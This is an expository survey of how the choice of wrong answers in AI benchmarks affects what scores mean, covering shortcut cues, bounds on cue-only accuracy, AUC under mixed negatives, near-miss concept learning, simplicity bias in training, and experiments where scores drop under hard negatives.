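# Shortcut cues and understanding in benchmark tasks with easy and hard wrong answers

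## What makes a wrong answer easy or hard?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. In many benchmarks, the system has to tell something correct from something incorrect. The correct answer, or the example that fits the concept being tested, is called the positive. The incorrect ones are called negatives or, in multiple-choice exams, distractors. What a good score means depends heavily on the negatives. A system needs very little knowledge of horses to tell a horse from a kitchen, but a good deal to tell one breed of horse from another.

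The same form appears in quite different tasks. The most familiar is multiple choice. A worked example in the instructions behind *MMLU-Pro* (2024), an exam-style test of general knowledge, is a question about the capital of France with the options Paris, Madrid, Rome and Berlin. In image-caption matching, the system receives a caption and has to find the matching picture, which *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) places among 24 others. In concept detection, the system must decide whether a given concept is present in a text. *AxBench* (2025) builds such tests by having a language model write some responses that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others that do not. In other tasks, the system must infer the concept itself. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) supplies six images that show an unnamed concept and six that do not,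 and the system must decide which group each of two further images belongs to. The format comes from Bongard problems, a family of visual puzzles.

One concept in that benchmark is "animals are running". Suppose the positive is a photograph of horses galloping across a field. An empty kitchen is an unrelated negative. Cows asleep in a barn partly overlap with the concept. Children running in the same field are a minimal edit, because changing one named element of the positive is enough to make the picture a negative. The table shows how four simple rules perform on these pictures.

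| The rule says yes if the picture shows | Horses running in a field (positive) | Empty kitchen | Cows asleep in a barn | Children running in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal | right | right | wrong | right |
| something running | right | right | right | wrong |
| a field | right | right | right | wrong |
| an animal running | right | right | right | right |

If kitchens are the only negatives, all four rules get full marks, so the score doesn't show which one a system uses. Wu and colleagues avoid randomly chosen images because a model could solve the problem by recognising "animals" and ignoring the rest. Closer negatives work better, but each catches only some of the partial rules. The sleeping cows expose the first rule but not the next two, while the children expose the next two but not the first.

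A zoologist would also count the children as animals, which would make the picture a false negative, an item labelled incorrect that is in fact correct. Such disputes become more likely as negatives get closer in meaning to the positive. A negative is easy when its meaning is far from that of the positive and hard when it is close.

### Ways of making negatives

The simplest method is to draw wrong answers at random from the rest of the data. A more careful one is to draw near neighbours, which requires an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* encoded the captions of 5,000 images and, for each image, kept the 24 others with the most similar captions. The encoder was separate from the systems under test, so that no system's own errors would shape the candidates.

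A wrong answer can be a minimal edit of the correct one, with a word or an entity swapped. Another example in the *MMLU-Pro* instructions is about the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating members without one. The wrong options keep most of that statement but extend the veto to all members or swap the two numbers.

People can also write negatives from scratch. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers did this for SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or cannot be true given another, the premise. Workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

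Language models now write many of these wrong answers. *MMLU-Pro* has a model expand four options to ten by adding six that are "plausible but incorrect". *DIVER* (2025), a search system, trains on generated passages that share a keyword with the query but not its meaning. For "How to grow roses", the passage could be about rose-coloured lipstick or the Wars of the Roses. *DIVER* labels these passages hard negatives, and they are hard for a system that matches keywords, although their meaning is far from the query's.

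The last method, mining, uses a model to rank a pool of candidates and takes the highly ranked items not labelled correct as negatives. Some of these may be correct but unlabelled, so *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which searches page images, discards any candidate whose similarity to the query is at least 95% of the true page's. If the true page scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76.

For *HellaSwag*, a test of choosing the right continuation of a short text, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) combined generation with mining in a procedure they named adversarial filtering. A language model writes many wrong endings. A classifier is trained on one part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, generated endings that the classifier spots easily are replaced with new ones. These steps repeat with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.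 Human readers then remove any generated ending that seems realistic.

### Two senses of "hard"

Researchers call a wrong answer "hard" either because it is close in meaning to the right answer or because models often mistake it for the right answer. The two properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for models that play fictional characters, compared the fifth of its questions whose wrong options most resembled the right answer with the fifth whose wrong options resembled it least. Questions were consistently more difficult when the wrong options were closer to the right answer.

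Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, vary how close the wrong answers are within each item. Each item pairs a short scenario with the proverb that fits it and three that do not: one on the same theme, one from another theme whose wording an encoder rates as a near match, and one from a random theme. In Arabic, the near match accounted for 34.4% of the errors made by 14 models, the same-theme proverb for 31.2% and the random one for 26.9%. The gap between the near match and the random proverb was 16.2 percentage points for the largest Gemma 3 model, but the smallest had hardly any gap, as with guessing. In Amharic, where most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, each kind of wrong proverb accounted for about a third of the errors. So closeness produces extra errors only in a system competent enough to rule out the distant options.

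*HellaSwag* is the best example of wrong answers that are hard for models but easy for people. Its filter kept the wrong endings that fooled a classifier, and these were fluent, on-topic nonsense. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time, while BERT-Large, a leading language model of 2019, managed 47.3%, with chance at 25%. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a newer model annotate the 10,042 public validation items and found utterly implausible wording among the wrong options in 85.1% of them. One ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Such options were hard only because of the limits of models at the time. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 32B, a far larger model, picked the right ending in about 92% of items, although their wording had not changed.

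A negative can also be close in meaning and still be easy for a model. Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, studied a network that learns to match two altered views of one image against a pool of other images, and measured hardness by the network's own similarity scores. The hardest 5% of negatives were closer in category to the image being matched. Among roughly the easier half, however, easier negatives were closer in category, and the very easiest were almost as close as the hard ones. Many of these were pairs of similar dog breeds that the network had learned to push apart. Most of the hardest 0.1% belonged to the same category as the image, which makes them false negatives if the correct answer is defined by category.

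Hardness in the second sense depends on the model and its stage of training. Negatives that are hard for one model may not be hard for another, as *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) points out, and they can become easier after a few rounds of training. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) instead measures hardness by the similarity of captions, because a model's own scores are what training has to correct at first. Whole questions can also be hard relative to models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted a multiple-choice question only if all but one of a panel of leading models got it wrong, with the one exception allowed because a model might guess correctly. That rule controls how often models fail, but not how close the wrong options are to the right one. Models' errors are also a poor proxy for people's. When language models simulated school pupils in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), their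 most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31–47% of items.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, placed other problems around a target problem in the same prompt. They call these distractors, although none is an answer option. Making the distractors resemble the target lowered accuracy in arithmetic and especially in analogies, where they suggested a competing operation or rule. It did not lower accuracy when the task was to follow a chain of facts, because the names in the question already identified the right chain. Resemblance does harm when it affects the information that a system needs for its answer.

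The term "hard negative" is best kept for wrong answers that are close in meaning to the correct one. How often models mistake a wrong answer for the correct one is a separate finding, which should be reported with the model and the test date.

### Cues, shortcuts and understanding

A cue is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the test data but is not what the test is meant to measure. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on a cue. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*. A passage describes a student magazine "begun" in September 1876, and the question is when the journal came out. A careful reader connects "begun" with "came out" and the magazine with the journal. A system can answer without making these connections, because the question starts with "when" and the passage contains only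 one date.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* why an ordinary test set fails to reveal which cue a network uses. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when the positions varied. A network could have done well on the original test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, so only pictures that broke the link between these cues could show which one it used.

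This suggests a working definition of understanding: as far as a test can show, a system understands a concept to the extent that its answers follow the concept when the cues suggest a different answer. For "animals are running", the example of the children in the field contains the cue but not the concept. A dog running through a kitchen fits the concept but lacks its usual surroundings, which makes it a hard positive. Hard positives are correct items that lack the concept's usual surface features, or that have been reworded without changing their meaning. A test needs both kinds of item, because a system that rejected anything unusual would handle the children correctly but miss the dog. This definition is limited, since it concerns only behaviour and covers only the cues that somebody thought to separate from the concept.

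By 2017 researchers had found such shortcuts in several kinds of test. Systems that answered questions about images relied on biases in the data, and models trained only on the endings of stories did well at picking the right ending. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, and about 53% on MultiNLI. An experiment that withholds part of each item is called a partial-input test, and its score is a blind baseline. Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns that gave labels away annotation artifacts, and traced them to the crowd workers' habits. For example, "nobody" signalled a contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The official instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs running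 through a field with a sample entailment about animals outdoors, may have encouraged some of these habits. In 2019 *HellaSwag* tried to remove such patterns automatically. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases with others from vision and medicine under the name shortcut learning, and included an example from animal psychology, in which rats seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in data written by language models rather than crowd workers.

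### Chance, balanced accuracy and AUC

Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options, 10% with ten, and 4% with 25 candidate images. Raw accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) tested versions of the model Llama-3.1-8B on questions with two to ten options, and average accuracy fell from 78.7% with two to 56.7% with ten. Subtracting chance level from accuracy, then dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance level, gives a scale on which guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. On that scale, accuracy fell only from 0.57 to 0.52. This correction is accurate only if every wrong option is plausible. If the topic alone rules out two of four options, a guess between the remaining two succeeds half the time, so the effective chance level is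 50% rather than 25%.

Yes-or-no tasks need a different measure because they may have unequal numbers of positives and negatives. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, a system that always answers no is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, which gives this system (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines a task where a language model judges whether marked words in a snippet fit a written explanation of a feature inside another model. A rule that outputs yes whenever the middle word is marked, without using the explanation, scored 0.979 on marks that Chen reconstructed from the pipeline's code. The language models that read the explanation scored 0.838. Chen also derives an upper limit on the scores such rules can reach.

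When a system scores items instead of giving verdicts, the usual measure is AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a detector that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1 even if its threshold for "yes" is useless. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a text encoder had a mean AUC of 0.679 before training. Training with negatives from other questions raised it to 0.705, while training with wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. The paper's explanation is that topic alone often separates answers to different questions.

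An average over mixed negatives can hide a complete failure on the hard ones. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests detectors on concepts from *AxBench*, each with 36 positives, 36 random negatives and two to eight hard negatives. For the concept of references to JSON, a text format for data, a hard negative is code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. If the set has eight hard negatives and none of the random ones concerns programming, a detector that responds to programming in general will be right on all 36 positives and on 36 of the 44 negatives. Its balanced accuracy and AUC will both be 0.91. Without the random negatives, both would be 0.5.

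## How can a system score well without the concept?

The highest score a rule such as the programming detector can reach depends only on how often its cue occurs among the positives and among the negatives. Chen gives the exact limit for any rule that uses only a cue, restating known results in statistics with a short proof.

### The highest score a cue allows

Call the cue S. It can be a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a picture shows an animal, or something with many values, such as the length of a text. Let p₊(s) be the share of positives in which the cue has the value s, and p₋(s) the share of negatives. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart these two distributions are. It is the largest gap between positives and negatives in how often the cue falls within some set of values A:

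TV = max over A of |P₊(A) − P₋(A)| = ½ Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|

TV is 0 if the cue has the same distribution in both groups, and 1 if no value of the cue occurs in both. The two expressions are equal because the shares in each group add up to 1. The positives' total surplus at some values therefore equals their total deficit at the others, so the surplus is half of the summed absolute differences.

Now take any rule that reads only S, and let g(s) be the probability that it answers yes when the cue has the value s. Its rate of yes answers is Y₊ = Σ g(s)p₊(s) on positives and Y₋ = Σ g(s)p₋(s) on negatives. Yes is right for a positive and no is right for a negative, so the balanced accuracy is

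BA = ½(Y₊ + 1 − Y₋) = ½(1 + Y₊ − Y₋)

The only part that the rule can influence is the difference Y₊ − Y₋ = Σ g(s)[p₊(s) − p₋(s)]. Since g(s) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is greatest when the rule always answers yes to cue values that are more common among positives and always answers no to the rest. What is left is exactly the surplus, which equals TV. Therefore

BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

and the rule just described reaches the limit. If the cue has the same distribution in both groups, every rule that reads only the cue scores exactly 0.5. The argument also holds for the actual items in a test, with observed shares in place of probabilities, so anyone with the labels can calculate the limit for a cue they suspect.

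Suppose that the concept is again "animals are running" and the cue is that the picture shows an animal. All of the positives have the cue, as do 10% of random negatives and 90% of hard ones. A system that says yes to every animal then gets these scores:

| Negatives in the test | Share with an animal | TV | Balanced accuracy of the cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10% hard, 90% random | 18% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
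| Half hard, half random | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All hard | 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The rule is the same in each row, and so are the positives.

A cue can be useful even if correctness doesn't steadily rise or fall with it. Imagine a test in which 20% of the correct texts are short, 60% medium and 20% long, while the incorrect texts are 50% short, 20% medium and 30% long. The differences are −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1, so TV is 0.4 and the limit is 0.70. A system reaches that limit by answering yes only for medium texts. Someone who checked only whether longer texts were more often correct would find the weaker rule of answering yes for both medium and long texts, which scores 0.65, and would underestimate how well a system can score from length alone.

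A score above the limit proves that the system used something besides the cue. On hard negatives alone, a system that relied only on the presence of animals would score at most 0.55, so a system that scores 0.80 must be using something else, though that could be another cue. A score below the limit doesn't prove that the system used the cue, since a system that knows the concept can also make mistakes. The language models Chen examined scored below the best cue rule, which left open how they reached their answers.

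### Why a few hard negatives barely move the total

AUC depends on the mix of negatives in a similar way. Let h be the share of hard negatives, and draw one positive and one negative at random. With probability h the negative is hard, and the chance that the positive outranks it is then the AUC on hard negatives. Otherwise, the chance is the AUC on random ones. Ties count half in each case, so

AUC = (1 − h) × AUC(random) + h × AUC(hard)

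With more kinds of negatives, the total is still the average of their AUCs, weighted by how common each kind is. A yes-or-no cue used as a score has an AUC equal to its balanced accuracy, so the last column of the table could equally be headed AUC. (With more than two values, the AUC can be higher. In the example of text length, ranking medium texts first, long ones second and short ones last gives 0.72.)

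If 5% of negatives are hard, raising the AUC on them from 0.60 to 0.90 adds only 0.015 to the total. Balasubramanian and Feizi's concept-detection sets combine 36 random negatives with as few as two hard ones. With two, a detector could rank both hard negatives above every positive and still have an AUC of 36/38, or 0.95. Working backwards from the published total to the AUC on hard negatives doesn't help much, because if they make up 5% of negatives, a rounding error of 0.005 in the total becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate.

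The mix of random and hard negatives can also decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose one system has an AUC of 1.00 on random negatives and 0.60 on hard ones, while the other has 0.96 and 0.85. If 5% of the negatives are hard, the first system leads by 0.98 to 0.95. The second leads once the hard share passes about 14%, and at 50% it is ahead by 0.91 to 0.80. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) covers the general case, in which the proportions of several groups change while each group stays the same.

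The simple average is valid only if every kind of negative is compared with the same positives. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which concerns clinical risk scores, splits both positives and negatives between two patient groups. The overall AUC then has four terms, because each group's positives are also compared with the other group's negatives. These cross-group comparisons matter when a benchmark pools many concepts into one AUC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a model can rank items well within every cluster and still have a poor overall AUC because its scores are inconsistent between clusters.

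### What a near miss rules out

So far, hard negatives have differed from random ones only in how often they contain a single cue. Research on concept learning describes more precisely what each negative can reveal. In 1970 Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of children's blocks. It relied on what he called near misses, which are not examples of the concept but have much in common with examples that are. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold et al., 2021) contrasts a far miss for the arch, a tower of several cubes, with a near miss, a roof on two pillars with no space between them.

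In *Lecture 15*, a recorded class on learning, Winston describes a program that learns what an arch is. It starts with one arch, which it stores as a network of relations in which two upright blocks support a third. The first near miss has the same blocks without the support. Since only the support relations have disappeared, the program marks them as required. In the second near miss the uprights touch, so the program adds that they must not. In Winston's scheme, near misses always narrow the concept and positive examples always widen it. From an arch with a red top, the program learns that the top need not be white, and from one with a wedge on top, that it need not be a brick.

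A far miss differs from the arch in too many ways for the program to tell which difference matters. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) makes the same point about conjunctions, concepts that require several conditions at once. With five yes-or-no features, there are ten possible requirements, since the concept may require each feature to be present or absent. One positive example eliminates five of them. An ordinary negative example shows only that at least one requirement failed, not which one.

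"Animals are running" is a conjunction, so we can count the rules that each negative exposes as wrong. Suppose the system requires some, all or none of three features: an animal, something running, and a field. There are 2³ = 8 such rules, from "any picture" to "an animal running in a field", and all of them accept the horses in the field. A negative exposes a rule as wrong if it has every feature the rule requires, because the rule then accepts it. A negative with k of the three features therefore exposes 2ᵏ rules.

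| Negative | Features present | Rules it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | none | 1 of 8 |
| Cows asleep in a barn | animal | 2 of 8 |
| Cows asleep in a field | animal, field | 4 of 8 |
| Children running in a field | running, field | 4 of 8 |

A negative that lacks just one feature exposes half of all the rules, however many features there are. With ten features, that is 512 of 1,024 rules. A negative with none of the features exposes only one rule, and a thousand different kitchens would all expose that same one.

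The last two pictures in the table together expose six of the eight rules. The remaining two are "an animal running" and "an animal running in a field". No further negative can separate them, because any picture that fits only one of them shows an animal running somewhere other than a field, which makes it a positive. Only a hard positive, such as the dog running through a kitchen, can expose the rule that requires a field.

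This way of counting goes back to Tom Mitchell's idea of a version space, the set of hypotheses that fit all the examples so far. Each new example removes some, as *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* explains. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) ask how few examples a teacher needs to rule out every concept but one, and call such a set of examples a teaching sequence. For conjunctions that only require features to be present, *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) uses one positive example with only the relevant features present, then one negative example for each relevant feature, with only that feature absent. If the concept may also require features to be absent, the number needed is min(r + 2, n + 1), where r of the n features are relevant, according to *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*.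 With two relevant features out of ten, four examples are enough.

A teaching sequence also works as a test, because the true concept is the only rule under consideration that gets every item right. That result depends heavily on which rules those are. Goldman and Kearns describe a case with one concept that accepts everything and, for each item, another concept that rejects only that item. To confirm the first concept, a teacher has to show every item, because each item rules out only one alternative. A system whose mistakes are isolated and arbitrary would be just as hard to catch. Near misses efficiently expose systems that ignore a whole element of the concept.

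### One cue defeated, another left intact

Hard negatives can even be worse than random ones at exposing a particular cue. Suppose a benchmark makes all its hard negatives by replacing the animals with people and changing nothing else. The animal is then present in every positive and in no negative, so TV is 1 and the rule "say yes to any animal" scores 1, compared with 0.95 on the random negatives above. Although each hard negative is a minimal edit, together they test only whether the system notices the animal. If half of the negatives instead remove the running and keep the animal, a rule that checks only for the animal or only for running can score at most 0.75.

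For concepts with more elements, spreading the edits evenly is not enough to bring the average down. If a concept has k elements and each negative lacks exactly one, a system that ignores one element is wrong on 1/k of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − 1/(2k). This is 0.75 for two elements and 0.90 for five. The system scores zero on the negatives that lack the ignored element, but only a breakdown by element would show this.

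Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* that the value of contrasts depends on how well they match the concept. In their model, a learner asks about an item and receives its label, along with the closest item that has the opposite label. If the concept is a conjunction of features that must be present, one question is enough, because the learner can ask about an item with no features and the closest positive item will have exactly the required ones. A learner without contrasts needs as many questions as there are features. The single question works only because the learner knows that it will receive the closest item.

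The advantage almost disappears for a concept that holds when an odd number of certain features are present. Changing any one of those features reverses the label, so the source of the contrasts can change the same feature every time and reveal nothing about the others. The learner then needs at least m − 1 questions for m features. In another of their examples, an added feature reverses the label of every item, and contrasts become useless because the closest opposite can always be the same item with that feature switched. The word "not" works similarly in language. If every hard negative in a test were the correct sentence with "not" inserted, the hard negatives would be minimal edits but would reveal nothing about whether a system had understood the rest of the sentence.

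### How much a high score proves

A high score on easy negatives is weak evidence that a system has the concept, because we would expect nearly the same score from a system without it. Suppose one system follows the concept and is right on 95% of negatives of any kind, while another follows the animal cue and is right on 90% of random negatives and 10% of hard ones. A correct answer to a random negative is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely from the first system as from the second. For a hard negative, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If the answers are independent, it takes about 42 correct answers in a row on random negatives to provide as much evidence as one correct answer on a hard negative. A test of thousands of items could provide that much evidence, but only if both error rates were known precisely, and a slightly better cue that was right on 95% of random negatives would remove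 the difference altogether.

Easy negatives remain useful for finding systems that have neither the concept nor the cue, but they are much less useful for choosing between systems that do equally well. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who found throughout machine learning that models with equivalent performance in training often diverge on the data they are used on. They call this underspecification.

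The conclusion to draw from a high score also depends on how likely the system was to have learned the cue. Experiments on trained networks suggest that training often produces systems that follow cues. If it seldom did, even weak evidence might be enough to conclude that a high-scoring system had learned the concept.

### Why training favours simple cues

Shah and colleagues (2020) tested this by combining two well-known image collections. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 always beside a car and a 1 always beside a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues found that the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph made no difference, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed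 this. But the 2026 paper examined the most important components of what such networks learn and found that the networks generally do learn features of the photograph. A network may have learned more about the photograph, the more complex feature, than its answers show.

The preference for simple features can persist even when they are less accurate. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few coarse patterns in images although the fine detail predicted the label better. The paper attributes this to gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each parameter. Gradients for the simple feature grow steadily while those for the complex one fluctuate, and once the network starts to rely on the simple feature, little signal remains for learning the other. Training may not be the whole cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep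 Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that networks with random weights are already biased towards simple functions because of the mathematical functions their units apply.

In language, Lai and colleagues compared how much training and capacity a model needs with and without a shortcut. They wrote two versions of each question, one that a shortcut could solve and one that required recognising a paraphrase. In one set of questions, the shortcut was to match the question word to the right type of answer. The language model BERT reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct answers) of 90% on its training data after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the paraphrase version. When they limited how many of BERT's 768 output units it could use, 96 were enough for 91% on the shortcut version, while the paraphrase version took 384.

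Lai and colleagues then varied the share of training questions that the shortcut could solve. BiDAF, an older and simpler reading model, scored 69% on new paraphrase questions when all of its training questions required paraphrase, but 55% when 90% of them allowed the shortcut. They suggest that the remaining questions had too little effect on training for the model to learn a better method. Training minimises an average, and as with mixed negatives, a small share of hard items contributes little to it.

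*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between the number of bits needed to describe a rule and the number needed to describe the labels that the rule fails to predict. A learner that minimises the total moves to a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the bits saved on the labels to exceed the extra bits needed for the longer rule. Hard negatives can reduce the amount of data required. In training data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, knowing whether an animal is present leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label if the negatives are random, but 0.95 bits if they are hard. If the full concept predicts every label and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the animal cue, it gives the smaller total after about 4,100 examples with random negatives and about 1,100 with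 hard ones.

In experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicts. However, more data does not always help, because it can lead a network to learn a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere and that it would not have learned from a smaller data set.

A preference for simple functions can help a network. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews a large body of work that links this preference to networks' ability to handle new data, including experiments in which strengthening it improved performance on images. The preference causes trouble when the cue is simpler than the concept and little in the data favors the concept. All of these experiments trained networks on data that contained the cue. A general-purpose model that has never seen a benchmark's training data has had no chance to learn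 that data's accidental regularities, such as a typical answer length. But it has probably already learned to use topic and keywords, because they are useful guides in ordinary text.

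## How far do scores fall when only the wrong answers change?

The most direct way to measure how much a score depends on shortcut cues is to change only the wrong answers. Researchers have run versions of this experiment on summaries, pictures, captions and databases of facts. Scores usually fall, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than eighty, and the size of the fall depends a good deal on where the hard wrong answers came from.

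### Wrong answers written by the model under test

The steepest fall in scores comes from *The Generative AI Paradox*, in which West and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that write good answers can also recognise them. In one task, GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article from a set of candidates. In another, it had to pick the conversational reply that agreed with a given document. People wrote the correct answers for both tasks.

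The wrong answers had three levels of difficulty. An easy one was the correct answer to another item, such as a summary of a different article. To make a moderately hard one, the researchers took the correct answer and replaced up to two names or other entities with random ones from the training data. To make a hard one, they replaced up to two entities in the source article with others of the same type from that article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. If a minister had criticised a union leader, for example, the altered article might have the union leader criticising the minister, and GPT-4 would produce a fluent but false summary.

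GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong answers were easy and 19% of the time when they were hard. Accuracy fell much less on the conversation task. People stayed accurate at every level of difficulty.

GPT-4's score of 19% is worse than guessing unless there were at least six candidates. If there were fewer, something must have drawn it towards the wrong summaries. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4 had written them. In a study by West and colleagues, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, mainly because they were longer, more elegant and more informative. If GPT-4 favours the same qualities, it could have chosen the more polished summary and overlooked the swapped names. The hard negatives removed topic as a cue, but their style may have become a new cue that favoured the wrong answer.

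Style probably doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because the moderately hard negatives kept the human wording apart from the replaced entities, and accuracy declined gradually across the three grades. A simple control would use a GPT-4 summary of the original article as the correct answer, so that every candidate had the same style. Without this control, 19% is a poor estimate of how many of the articles GPT-4 understood.

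The same study's image experiment avoids most of this problem. Midjourney, an image generator, made all the pictures from written prompts, so none came from the models under test. Those models were eight versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture fits a text. For each prompt, they chose the better of two pictures. An easy negative was a good picture made for another prompt, while a hard negative was made for the same prompt but contained a mistake that people could see. The models scored 99–100% with easy negatives and 46–76% with hard ones, while people scored 86–100% on the hard pairs. With chance at 50%, the models' scores on the corrected scale fell from about 1 to between −0.08 and 0.52.

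Some of these tests were small. One of the four prompt sets had only 42 hard pairs, so the margin of error is about 15 points, and seven of the eight models' scores on it are consistent with guessing. But every model's score fell on every set, so the overall result doesn't depend on any one set.

### Wrong answers that the models themselves ranked highly

Three years earlier, Safavi and Koutra (2020) found a similar fall in *CoDEx* for knowledge graphs, which are databases of three-part facts such as "Frédéric Chopin, occupation, composer". Their five models had to decide whether a statement of this kind was true. Half of the test statements were true, so chance was 50%.

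The usual way to make a false fact is to replace the last part of a true one with a random entry from the database, and the models were 97–99% accurate on facts made this way. When Safavi and Koutra instead chose replacements according to how often each entry appears in last position, accuracy fell to 92–93%, so at least part of the original score had depended on some entries rarely appearing there. For the hard negatives, they took the models' own top ten predictions, kept those of the right type that were missing from the database, and checked by hand that they were false. These included "Chopin, occupation, conductor" and the claim that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO, when it is only a World Heritage Site. Accuracy on the hard negatives was 80–84%.

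The ranking of the models also changed. On the larger of the two test sets, TransE scored highest of the five models on the usual test with random negatives, at 98.6%, but lowest with hard negatives, which are false but plausible, at 79.7%.

This experiment is partly circular. A false fact could become a hard negative only if at least one of the five models had ranked it highly, so the test consists partly of the models' known mistakes. A sixth model not used in the selection might have done better. Measuring how much this matters requires separating a model's own mistakes from those of other models.

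### Four sources of negatives for the same questions

Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, tested this on six models that score how well an image and a caption match, including CLIP and two built on Qwen models. They started from a gap in results on SVO-Probes, a benchmark that pairs each caption with a correct photograph and a wrong one that differs in subject, verb or object. The models chose the correct photograph of the two 82–91% of the time. When they had to find it among all 13,285 photographs in the collection, they ranked it first for only 9–14% of captions.

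These two results are hard to compare, partly because guessing succeeds half the time in one test and almost never in the other. Also, many of the photographs that the models ranked first fitted the caption but were counted as wrong because they weren't labelled as matches. Beňová and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which only the negatives differed. They took 100 captions and the 100 matching photographs, collected each model's top ten results for each caption and photograph, and had people mark the wrong ones. They then measured how often a model scored the correct item above a negative. The negatives came from four sources: random draws, the benchmark's own handcrafted set, wrong results retrieved only by other models, and wrong results retrieved by the model itself. Each comparison used one negative, so chance was always 50%.

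They repeated this with SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs a photograph with one of its captions and an altered version of that caption. This time OpenAI's model o3, rather than people, judged the results. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Source of the negatives | SVO-Probes, finding an image | SVO-Probes, finding a caption | SugarCrepe, finding a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
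| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Handcrafted for the benchmark | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| Retrieved only by other models | 81% | 84% | 99% |
| Retrieved by the model itself | 32% | 35% | 77% |

On SVO-Probes, the handcrafted negatives are harder than random ones but easier than other models' wrong results. The paper's abstract gives scores of 85% on the handcrafted negatives and 77% on other models' wrong results, but these are the lowest scores in each category. The averages are about 91% and 82%. The gap was 6 to 11 points for individual models and was statistically significant for all six in both directions.

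The last row of the table shows how much circularity can lower scores. A model's own wrong results are in the pool because it ranked them near the top, often above the correct item, so a low score is almost guaranteed. The row above has a milder bias, towards high scores. It uses other models' wrong results that the model had left out of its own top ten, so they can outrank the correct item only when that item is also outside the top ten. This happened for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and direction. On those queries alone, accuracy was 79–91% with handcrafted negatives and 63–74% with other models' wrong results, so the averages in the table probably understate the difference.

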